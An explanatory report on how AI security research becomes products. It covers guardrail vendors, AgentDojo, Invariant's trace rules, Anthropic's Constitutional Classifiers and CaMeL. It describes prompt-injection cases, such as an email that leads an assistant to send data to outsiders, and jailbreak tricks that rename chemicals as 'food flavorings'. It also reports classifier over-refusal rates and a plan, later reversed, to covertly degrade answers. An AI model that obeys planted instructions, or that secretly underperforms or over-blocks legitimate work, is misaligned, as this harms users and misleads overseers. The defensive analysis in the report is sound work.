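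Gray Swan promotes the data used to train its products. The company runs Arena, an online contest in which people compete for prizes by attacking AI models. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) reports that Arena has produced more than a million records of attacks. Gray Swan uses these records to train the models behind Cygnal and its automated attacker, Shade.

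A likely reason for the change is that circuit breaking alters a model's weights. A hospital that rents a closed model from OpenAI can't alter its weights, but it can put a filter around the model. Gray Swan might still use some form of circuit breaking inside Cygnal's own classifier, but this isn't clear from the company's public descriptions.

### Virtue AI

*DecodingTrust* (2023), the paper Virtue AI relies on in its publicity, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but didn't propose a defence. It assessed the models from eight perspectives: toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, machine ethics, fairness and three kinds of robustness. GPT-4 usually did better on standard benchmarks, but it was more vulnerable to jailbreaking prompts, possibly because it followed misleading instructions more precisely.

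The academics Bo Li, Dawn Song, Carlos Guestrin and Sanmi Koyejo founded Virtue AI. *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (Axios, April 2025) described three products: an automated testing platform, guardrails for general AI tools and guardrails for agents. SecurityWeek reported that the testing platform, VirtueRed, has more than 100 attack algorithms and covers over 320 safety categories. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it also looks for guardrails so strict that they block routine requests.

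VirtueRed follows most naturally from DecodingTrust, since both test models for weaknesses and cover some of the same subjects, such as privacy leaks. But these descriptions don't specify which of the 100 algorithms, if any, came from the paper. The link to VirtueGuard, the company's guard models, is weaker because a benchmark can reveal that a model leaks private data but can't block the leak. Virtue AI could have trained its guard models on examples from DecodingTrust, which would be a real connection, but its product descriptions don't show that it did.

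The newer products are further from the founding research. TechIntelPro's *Virtue AI Launches AgentSuite for Enterprise AI Agent Security* lists VirtueRed, a tool that validates an agent's connections to other software, a guardrail for its actions and a central gateway. It names DecodingTrust as research behind the suite, but DecodingTrust's main results are about two chat models from 2023. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of workshops on trustworthy language models, calls such benchmarks valuable "snapshots" of a single point in time.

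In June 2026, most of the founders (Li, Song and Koyejo) left for Meta along with other members of the team, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Virtue AI carried on under a new chief executive, who had joined as head of sales that April. The company's announcement, *Virtue AI announces leadership transition to drive its mission forward*, still described its technology as "built on award-winning foundational research". In October, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta was letting go of the people it had hired, which a spokesperson attributed to clashing work styles.

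### What carried over

| Company | Founding research | First product | Latest product | Founding methods documented in the latest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamo AI | Federated learning with privacy protections | Federated learning tool | DynamoEval and DynamoGuard | None |
| Robust Intelligence | Attacks on classifiers | Firewall for predictive models | Firewall for LLMs (up to the 2024 sale) | None |
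| Gray Swan | Circuit breakers | Cygnet, a modified Llama model | Cygnal and Shade | None |
| Virtue AI | DecodingTrust, an evaluation of GPT models | VirtueRed and VirtueGuard | AgentSuite, PolicyGuard and others | Virtue AI cites DecodingTrust but doesn't identify a component |

The last column records only what the companies have made public, and their private code could contain more of the founding research. Based on this public information, the cases fall into four patterns, and a company can move from one to another.

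Cygnet is the closest example of a research method going directly into a product. The people who developed circuit breakers built them into this model and published its test results, so anyone using it would have been using the method in the paper.

**The company rebuilds the method.** Dynamo AI needed new software for its original tool, which offered real federated learning, because a simulator can't connect real banks and hospitals. VirtueRed may be a rebuilt and much larger version of DecodingTrust. Microsoft's FIDES is a clearer example of this than either, since the paper and the module both rely on trust labels.

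**Only the expertise carries over.** This best describes Robust Intelligence's LLM firewall and Gray Swan's current products. Gray Swan's founders spent years breaking models, and the company now collects attacks on a large scale and trains its products on them. DynamoGuard probably belongs here too, though knowing how to keep hospital data private is less directly useful for catching jailbreaks.

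Only the researchers' reputation carries over, though this is hard to prove from outside because product descriptions reveal little about the expertise behind them. Li, Song and Koyejo were still at Virtue AI when it developed AgentSuite and PolicyGuard, a tool for writing and enforcing custom policies, so their knowledge probably shaped both. It will shape each later version less, but the company can keep citing their awards indefinitely.

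### Why a company might be right to change course

Customers rarely have the problem that a paper solves. *为什么是 Virtue AI？* ("Why Virtue AI?"), an interview-based profile of Li on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, contrasts how researchers and customers approach AI security. Researchers divide it into topics such as robustness and privacy, each with its own definitions and datasets. A bank's head of security wants to know whether a system is safe to put into use, which means asking how to test it beforehand, how to protect it afterwards, who can access what, and what records an auditor will see. A better benchmark score helps with only a small part of this.

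Customers' systems also change faster than research programmes do. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that most AI applications were chatbots when Arena opened in September 2024. By October 2026 the company was running a $300,000 contest for prompt injection attacks on agents. A defence that only stopped chatbots from giving harmful answers would miss much of what these customers now worry about.

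Expertise can therefore be worth more than any single method. Robust Intelligence is a typical example. A small team moved quickly to a new kind of AI, and the new product's first pilot with a paying customer exposed major vulnerabilities in that customer's system. But if three people could plan to have a working LLM firewall in six weeks, a first version may not have required much of the Harvard research, and competitors without professors could presumably have built one too. The sale to Cisco doesn't settle how much the research mattered, because a buyer may pay for staff, customers or a good position in a growing market.

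A stronger argument is that the founding method may fail under attack, as most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested did. Gray Swan would have served its customers badly if it had kept selling circuit breakers mainly because its founders invented them.

### What buyers may wrongly infer

Sales material can mislead buyers when it still cites founding papers whose methods the product no longer uses. In April 2025, Virtue AI announced that its technology "builds directly on groundbreaking research", including an award-winning paper by its founders. In the same press release, it promised guard models "over 30 times faster than alternatives" with 40–50% better performance. A hurried buyer could take the award as support for those figures. The paper is probably DecodingTrust, which evaluated OpenAI's models and did not measure VirtueGuard's speed or accuracy.

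Claims that a product "builds on" research, or similar phrases, are hard to call false because they can mean that the product shares code with the research, uses a redesigned method, or applies a general lesson the founders learned. Buyers are paying for something very different in each case.

Gray Swan's funding announcement promotes the founders' decade of research, while its product page describes Cygnal as "Built for production, not research". The second description is more helpful to a buyer. The circuit breakers paper's figure of 3.8% of attacks getting through comes from a retrained Llama model, whereas Cygnal is a filter. Cygnal could let through more or fewer attacks than that, and a buyer can't tell which from the paper.

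The founders' record is still some evidence. People who have broken many defences are more likely to notice when their own is weak, so a buyer choosing between two untested products could sensibly prefer theirs. But the record is evidence about the team, so it no longer applies once the team leaves.

### What a company would have to publish

To show that a product uses a paper's method, a company would have to name the component that uses it, give the version and explain what changed. Virtue AI might only need to list the DecodingTrust tests that VirtueRed still runs. That would show a connection between the research and the product, but not whether the connection matters.

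To show how much a research method contributes to its product, the company would have to run the product with and without the method on the same tests, and report both the attacks stopped and the false positive rate. Zou and colleagues did this for circuit breakers when they compared Llama before and after retraining. Gray Swan could similarly test its current claim that new attacks from Arena make Cygnal better. It could train one copy of the classifier on public attacks and another on Arena attacks, then test both on attacks discovered later. If the Arena copy did clearly better, that result would give buyers a much better reason to choose Cygnal than any of the founders' older papers do.

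Dynamo AI has published part of what a buyer needs. Its *Inside Foundation Guardrails* sets a minimum standard for releasing a guardrail: a false positive rate below 10% and an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of at least 0.9 out of 1 (the post prints "0.9%", presumably by mistake). But the scores come from the company's own benchmark, and outsiders can't tell how hard it is without the test items or at least an independent evaluator's results.

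Researchers can publish more, even about a tool that a bank might use. With *DynaGuard* (2026), Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues released guard models that check text against rules the user writes, along with a dataset for training and testing them. Despite the similar name, the project has no connection to DynamoGuard. It involved the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One. Capital One's Bayan Bruss is quoted in UMIACS's *UMD and Capital One Team Reinvent AI Guardrails* (2025) as saying that policies change and "you don't want a model that needs retraining every time". If a company later sold a product based on DynaGuard, a customer could run the published model and the product on the same examples to see what had changed.

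Arena's unpublished attacks are valuable to Gray Swan because competitors don't have them, and releasing them too early would help criminals. But the company could keep the attacks secret and still publish the results of a with-and-without test, or let an outside evaluator run the test under a confidentiality agreement. It could also say that the founding method is no longer in the product. The company would lose a little prestige, but the hospital would know not to rely on the founding paper to understand the product.

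## Turning a prototype into a tool that runs on live traffic

Researchers can fix and restart a prototype that crashes during a test, but a runtime tool has to handle a customer's messages as they arrive, and its mistakes can block an urgent email or let a stolen one out. Its makers therefore have to settle questions that a research paper can mostly leave open: where the tool sits, what data it may access, how long it may take, what happens when it fails, and who writes and updates its rules.

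Invariant Labs, an ETH Zurich spin-off founded in 2024, built Guardrails, which checks an agent's actions against written rules. Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from jailbreaking its Claude models.

### Where the tool sits

An input check can save money, because a blocked request never reaches the expensive main model, but it has to predict how that model would respond. An output check examines the actual response, but users either wait for the check or start reading an answer that may stop halfway.

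Much of the danger from an agent lies in its actions. A check that runs just before an assistant sends an email can inspect the recipient and still block the message. The same check can't stop a jailbroken chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon, because the explanation doesn't require a tool call. This is probably why Invariant Labs concentrated on actions and Anthropic on text.

According to Invariant Labs' *Invariant Guardrails*, the product sits between the customer's application and either its model provider or its MCP servers. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools such as email.) Customers can add the product without rewriting much of their code. But it can only check what passes through it, so it cannot check a tool that an employee connects directly to the agent. Researchers rarely have this problem because they control the whole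 agent. For *StepGuard* (2026), the researchers could insert their guard model before each tool ran.

### What the tool may see

A guardrail that receives only an outgoing email can check its recipient and wording. If it also has access to a stranger's message that the assistant has just read, there is a much better reason to block the email. But the guardrail then also handles the customer's inbox, which some customers, such as hospitals, may not be free to share.

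When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models. It said the data would help it detect new attacks and reduce false positives. Some outside evaluators responded by withholding their private test questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a planned alternative: automated monitoring of prompts and responses stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

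Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing the data. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) filled the simulated inboxes and calendars in their *AgentDojo* benchmark with dummy entries. They wrote some by hand, and generated others with LLMs and then inspected them.

### How long it may take

Chatbots show their answers as they write them. Keeping this feature means checking unfinished sentences instead of waiting for the complete answer.

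Small delays add up when an agent makes many tool calls. Some AgentDojo tasks need as many as 18, so a guardrail that took a third of a second to check each call would add six seconds to the task. Checking a tool's name and a recipient's address against a rule takes very little computing. Using another LLM to check the call takes longer and costs more, but an LLM can make judgements that a simple rule can't. AgentDojo's three standard measures cover completed tasks and successful attacks but not time or cost, so a defence could rank first and still be too slow to sell.

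### What happens when it fails

A guardrail will sometimes crash or take too long to respond. If it "fails open", the assistant carries on without it, and if it "fails closed", the assistant stops until the guardrail works again. Failing open makes sense for a guardrail that catches minor embarrassments, where an outage would do more harm than a few missed messages. Failing closed is safer for a hospital's outgoing email, because an attacker could effectively switch off a guardrail that fails open by overloading it. A company can also mix the two, for example by letting the assistant read and summarise emails during an outage but not send them.

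A safety tool can fail because of the software around its detector, even when the detector works. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) paid people to attack an early version of Anthropic's defence. In one report that seemed to show a complete break, the classifier had flagged the harmful output, but a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the flag. Testing only the classifier would not have revealed this error.

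The designers also have to decide what happens when the tool flags a request or action. The rules in a small open project by Interactive Inc. can block an action, warn about it or only record it. Recording is useful in the first weeks because it lets a customer count how many legitimate actions a new rule would have blocked. UiPath's *Custom guardrails* lets developers set conditions under which a person has to step in. Anthropic sends many blocked requests to a less capable Claude model to answer.

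Users may not be told when a safeguard has blocked or weakened a response. Anthropic originally planned to limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier LLMs without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised in a statement that Willison quotes, and made these interventions visible. Hiding a block gives attackers less information, but legitimate users then can't tell a guardrail from a bad answer, so they can't report false positives.

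Businesses that build on Claude also need to handle blocked requests in their own code. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that, unless a customer has configured a fallback, a blocked request returns code 200 and a stop reason. Code 200 is the web's ordinary code for success, so a program that checks only for error codes could mistake a refusal for an answer.

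### Who writes the rules and keeps them current

A vendor can save customers effort by writing one set of rules for everyone, but it won't know details specific to each customer, such as that a particular person isn't yet allowed to see the sales figures. Customers know these details but may never write them down. Merge lets customers describe in a sentence what they want to block, such as any information about a secret project. A separate evaluator compares each tool call with that description, so this layer screens nothing until a customer has written one.

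Archestra's *Guardrails* instead decides by fixed rules, without using a model. The company says a prompt injection therefore can't change the tool's decisions. That is an advantage, but an attacker can still look for a harmful action that the rules allow.

Updates also differ between written rules and classifiers. A customer can change a written rule in minutes, but somebody has to remember to do it whenever the agent gets a new tool. The maker of a classifier has to collect examples of a new attack, retrain the classifier and check that it hasn't started blocking harmless messages. Researchers write the policy and choose the tests for a paper, and their job ends at publication.

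### AgentDojo, the benchmark

Three of AgentDojo's six authors, Mislav Balunović, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, listed Invariant Labs as an affiliation alongside ETH Zurich. The other three, Edoardo Debenedetti, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, listed only ETH. The group built four simulated workplaces, wrote ordinary tasks and attacker's goals for each, and paired every task with every goal in the same workplace:

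| Simulated workplace | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one task, the user asks how many appointments they have today, and the attacker's goal might be to have the agent email a security code to an outside address. The benchmark puts the attacker's text where the agent will come across it while doing the user's task.

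Ordinary code then scores the result by inspecting the simulated workplace, for example by checking whether the email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use an LLM as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

The benchmark has three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker achieves their goal. A defence needs to do well on all three, since an agent that refused to do anything would have an attack success rate of zero while completing no user tasks.

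Models from 2024 solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and adding a separate injection detector lowered the rate to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried.

Debenedetti and colleagues warned against treating the attacks supplied with AgentDojo as a fixed test, because it is easy to build a defence against any single attack. They designed the benchmark so that others could add new attacks, much as Nasr and colleagues later did.

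Researchers still use the benchmark widely. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers. The benchmark has grown to more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), so a score means little without the version. *StepGuard* pairs it with AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. AgentDyn also includes helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence that blocks every instruction in an email would do badly on it.

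AgentDojo can't show whether a guardrail would act in time. Its scoring code runs after the agent has finished and checks, for example, whether an email is in the simulated workplace's "sent" folder. A runtime tool has to decide whether to block the email before it goes out, using only what has happened so far.

### One Guardrails rule at work

Guardrails works on a trace, the running record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. A customer writes rules that describe unwanted patterns in the trace. The following rule, adapted from examples in Invariant Labs' documentation, stops the assistant from emailing anyone outside the company once it has read the inbox:

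```
raise "No outside email after reading the inbox" if:
    (seen: ToolOutput) -> (call: ToolCall)
    seen is tool:get_inbox
    call is tool:send_email
    not match(".*@company[.]com$", call.function.arguments.recipient)
```

Invariant Labs' *Dataflow Rules* calls the arrow in the second line the flow operator. Here it means that a tool call comes after a tool result. The next two lines specify which tools, and the last line is true if the recipient's address doesn't end in "@company.com". The rule applies only if every line is true.

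Suppose the office worker asks for a summary of the morning's email, and the inbox contains Nate's request to send "confirmation" to an outside address.

1. The assistant asks to open the inbox. There is no earlier tool result in the trace, so the rule doesn't apply and the request goes through.
2. The inbox comes back with Nate's message in it. This fits the first half of the pattern, but the assistant hasn't tried to send anything yet.
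3. The assistant, taken in by Nate, tries to send the email. The trace now contains an inbox result followed by a send request, and the address is outside the company. Every line is true, so Guardrails raises the error and the email doesn't go out.

As with the simpler rule about company addresses, nobody had to recognise the attack, but an email to a colleague would have gone through.

The rule is also very blunt. A salesperson who asks the assistant to read a customer's email and reply to it would get the same error. The corresponding example in Invariant Labs' documentation is more lenient. It doesn't restrict the recipient and blocks the email only if a prompt injection detector flags the inbox. That lets the salesperson reply, but the rule is only as good as the detector, and text classifiers often miss friendly messages like Nate's.

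### What a trace rule cannot express

The rule can show that the assistant read the inbox before it tried to send an email, but not that the inbox caused the email. The trace would fit the pattern just as well if the user had planned all along to write to an accountant outside the company. FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL deal with this by tracking where each piece of data came from, but they require a more thorough redesign of the agent.

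A program also can't determine what the user wants. One example rule in *Dataflow Rules* blocks outgoing email if the user's message contains the word "send". A program can easily test for that word, but the word appears in both "send it now" and "don't send it yet". A model could judge the user's intent, but then the rule would depend on a model's judgement again.

A rule about sending email covers only that tool. An assistant with access to a calendar might leak the same information by inviting a stranger to a meeting and putting it in the description, so the customer needs a rule for every tool that can send information out. Some attacks don't need to send anything out. If an attacker plants an email falsely claiming that a supplier has changed its bank account, the assistant may repeat the claim in its summary, and the user may then pay the wrong person. Rules on outgoing tools wouldn't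 catch this, because the only tool call in the trace is the one that opened the inbox.

Even a rule that could work may contain a mistake. When Invariant Labs launched Guardrails, its announcement included a sample rule for stopping leaks to addresses outside a fictional company, with this pattern for the recipient:

```
.*@[^ourcompany.com$].*
```

In such patterns, square brackets normally stand for a set of single characters. The pattern therefore tests whether the first character after the @ is missing from that set, not whether the address contains the company's name. The rule blocks an address at gmail.com because "ourcompany.com" contains no "g", but it lets data go to an address at outlook.com because "o" is in the set. This was a sample in an announcement, not the product itself, and customers could have corrected it, but some would presumably have copied it. A test with two or three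 outside addresses could have revealed the problem.

### From written principles to a classifier

Anthropic also starts from written rules, but uses them to produce training data for its classifiers. Sharma and colleagues call these rules a constitution. It lists kinds of content to block, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and kinds to allow, such as high-school chemistry. Without the second list, the classifier would learn to block chemistry in general.

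A version of Claude without the usual training to refuse then writes requests in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers. Other software translates and rephrases these examples and wraps them in known jailbreaks, and a model invents more attacks. The researchers add ordinary harmless conversations and train two classifiers on all of this data. If a new danger appears, they can change the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

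The input classifier reads the user's request before the model answers. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there. Since the system can't take back a decision to stop, the researchers wanted the training to reflect this. They trained the classifier on a blend of two numbers:

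(1 − ω) × (estimate at this token) + ω × (highest estimate so far)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Early on, the classifier learns from every token, which keeps the training stable. Later, one high estimate counts against the rest of the answer, as it would in use.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first version. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They could earn up to $15,000 for getting it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No report they submitted contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But this version refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable.

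Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computation, using a smaller model, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. It reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, but still needed 23.7% more computation than the unprotected model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

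These much-quoted figures, including the 0.38 points, were measured on a different system from the one that people spent thousands of hours attacking. The system with the lower figures covered only chemical weapons, and the human testers had not attacked it. When the researchers applied the improved method to the original, broader constitution, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

### How the second version became cheaper

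Further attacks exposed a weakness in using two separate classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who told the model to refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". The output classifier didn't receive the request, and without it the answer looked harmless. Other attackers scattered pieces of a question through computer code and asked the model to reassemble them.

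The researchers' first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses but needed 50% more computation than the pair of classifiers it replaced. They then added a lighter classifier in front, which checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. A high false-alarm rate is acceptable at this first stage because the lighter classifier doesn't refuse anything itself.

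This "cascade" cut the compute used by the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4. Much of the saving came from updating the second-stage classifier, which alone accounted for a factor of three.

The largest saving in computation came from a linear probe, which reuses Claude's activations, the same kind of internal representations that circuit breakers disrupt. The probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for one open model, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

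In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then combines their scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

| System | Computation (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found by attackers | Live queries refused |
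|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system would add roughly 1% more computation if applied to traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. That fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%. The percentage would be higher for a main model that uses less computation, because the classifier would still use the same amount.

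The fall in refusals is less impressive than the 87% drop Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the newer paper's own comparison, the older system refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The final figure also comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored live traffic without acting on it. This is good evidence about false alarms, but it can't show how users would have reacted to the blocks.

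The counts of serious weaknesses are also small. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have exposed between one and two, so finding one in the final system doesn't show that it is stronger than the cascade. All three newer designs do look better than the older one. But experts working outside the bounty programme used considerable effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, which are methods that work on most forbidden questions.

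### The classifiers on Claude Fable

Anthropic describes the classifiers on Fable 5 as an extension of this earlier work. They cover far more, including most of biology at launch, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with 0.05%, because one session can contain many requests and because Anthropic blocked some harmless topics on purpose. Anthropic calls this over-blocking a "safety margin", which it can narrow as it gains confidence in the classifiers or widen if it loses confidence.

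In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the classifier for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff rewrote the constitution with advice from experts, used it to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model. The retraining followed the same steps as the 2025 paper, so the link between research and product is much better documented here than at any of the four companies in the previous section.

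Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. It reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more frequent blocks than on Opus 5. On Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, the classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a block with a document they haven't opened. Blocked biology questions go to Opus 5 and blocked hacking questions go to Opus 4.8, and users see a notice when this happens.

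Anthropic charges customers for requests that a biology classifier blocks before Claude has written anything. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. It doesn't charge for hacking requests blocked at the same point, partly because false positives are more common in that category.

### What a developer can do that a vendor can't

Anthropic had two advantages that a company like Invariant Labs, which Snyk later bought, usually lacks. It could read Claude's activations, which allowed it to build the low-compute probe, and it could try each new version on a month of live traffic from a very large number of users. It could also have retrained Claude itself. A vendor protecting another company's closed model sees only the text and tool calls that pass through its product, and only for customers who agree to share them.

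A vendor could still use some of Anthropic's improvements. Reading the request and the answer together doesn't require access to the model's internals, and neither does putting a classifier that uses little compute in front of one that uses more. If the model's weights are public, a vendor could even train its own probe.

Vendors have advantages too. They can protect a hospital that uses models from three developers and enforce rules about who may email whom, which Anthropic has no way of knowing. Customers can also check a written rule for themselves, as the outlook.com mistake shows. Anthropic's classifiers are much harder for outsiders to check. In June 2026, several independent organisations reported that they couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because the classifiers kept blocking their test questions or sending them to a weaker model.

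## What a formal result guarantees, and under which assumptions

The people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers could show only how the classifiers performed against the attacks they tried. A formal guarantee covers every attack of a stated type, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It holds only if its assumptions are true, and a company can easily break one of them while turning the research into a product.

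A guarantee has four parts. Take the rule that an email assistant may send mail only to addresses inside the company:

- The system modelled: a proof about the rule engine covers the email that passes through it, but not a second mail tool that an employee has connected directly to the assistant.
- The attacker allowed: the attacker can write any email, however persuasive, but can't edit the rule.
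- The property proved: no email goes to an outside address. An email to the wrong colleague is still possible.
- The assumptions: among other things, the pattern for company addresses has to be correct, which it wasn't in Invariant Labs' sample rule.

A proof can be entirely correct and still be of little use to a customer whose situation differs in one of these parts.

### Randomised smoothing

An attacker can often change an image classifier's answer by altering a photograph so slightly that people see no difference. Most early defences failed against stronger attackers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out exactly how much protection a method proposed by earlier researchers gives. Kolter later co-founded Gray Swan.

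The method makes many copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the alterations it protects against, so a slightly altered photograph produces almost the same set of noisy copies as the original. For a choice between two classes, the guarantee is:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

- R is the certified radius. The majority answer stays the same for every altered photograph whose distance from the original is less than R. To get the distance, square the change in each value, add up the squares and take the square root.
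- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, on the same scale as the values in the photograph.
- p is the probability that the ordinary classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. It has to be more than a half.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. Half the curve lies below 0, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, and 99% of it lies below about 2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

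Cohen and colleagues proved the theorem by finding which classifier an attacker could fool most easily, among all those that give the winning answer with probability p. That classifier divides the possible images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of size d lowers its probability of the winning answer from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above a half as long as d is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p). If the most easily fooled classifier keeps its answer, so does every other classifier with the same p, which is why the theorem needs no assumptions about how the classifier works.

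With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. In the worst case, a change of size 0.25 lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.91, and a change of size 0.5 lowers it to 0.63. A change of size 0.58 lowers it to one half, where the guarantee ends.

That radius is small for a photograph. A 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly, each can move by only 0.58/√150,528, or about 0.0015. Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness, so this is less than half of one level. The guarantee also covers an attacker who concentrates the change on 100 values and moves each by about 15 levels.

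### A certificate that relies on sampling

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning answer and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p, the probability of that answer. They set the bound so that it would be too high at most 0.1% of the time. To certify p = 0.99 this way, the network has to give the winning answer on about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies. If the lower bound isn't above a half, the procedure abstains.

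Each certificate therefore has up to a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, so a service that certified a million images could issue up to about a thousand false certificates.

Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds on the graphics card used in the experiments. A prediction from only 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but 100 copies can't support the same certificate, since even if all 100 agreed, the radius at σ = 0.25 would be about 0.375. The quick version also abstained on 12% of ordinary photographs, and an attacker can force it to abstain with changes smaller than the certified radius. A security product would then have to either let the input through or block it. If a company certified the slow voting procedure but shipped only the ordinary classifier inside it, the certificate wouldn't apply to the product.

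The method's accuracy is also modest. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it classified 49% of the test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The same classifier was right on 67% of images when there was no attack. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy fell to 12%.

Many ordinary changes are far outside the certified radius. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees moves every edge in it. If the pixel values change by 0.1 on average, the distance is at least 0.1 × 388, or about 39, which is 67 times the radius. The theorem doesn't cover the rotated image, though the classifier may still label it correctly.

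The certificate helps even less with Nate's email, because rewording a sentence isn't a small numerical change to a fixed set of values. Someone would first have to define a distance between emails, and two emails with the same meaning could still be far apart. The certificate also doesn't establish that an answer is right. If a type of image wasn't in the classifier's training data, the classifier may give the same wrong answer for all 100,000 copies, and the certificate would then guarantee that the answer stays wrong under small changes to the image.

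Few customers in this market worry about changes of 0.0015 to a pixel, so a company can't simply turn papers on certified robustness into a guardrail for email.

### How CaMeL handles one request

Cohen and colleagues got a guarantee by building something around a classifier they didn't trust. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and others at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes a similar approach for LLMs called CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"). Its designers accepted that a hostile email may fool any LLM that reads it, and limited what a fooled LLM can do.

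CaMeL uses two LLMs. The planner reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but never receives the emails or files involved. The quarantined model reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, but can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and attaches labels called capabilities to every piece of data. The labels record where the data came from and who may read it.

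Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The planner might write this program, simplified from an example that Willison gives:

```
message = read_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Which address is Bob's?", message)
send_email(to=address, body="See you at the meeting tomorrow.")
```

1. The planner writes all three lines before anyone opens the email. A stranger's instruction to forward the whole mailbox can't add a fourth line.
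2. The interpreter runs the first line and labels the email as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email. If the email contains the sentence "Bob has a new address" followed by the attacker's own, the model may well return the attacker's address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted because it came from an untrusted email.
4. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool. The policy might allow a known address and require the user's approval for any other. The attacker's address isn't known, so the interpreter stops and asks.

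Willison proposed the split between two LLMs in 2023, and he credits the CaMeL paper with finding a flaw in his design. Without the labels and the policy, the attacker could change the address in the third step and the reminder would go to the wrong person. The reminder is harmless, but an attacker could misdirect a contract in the same way.

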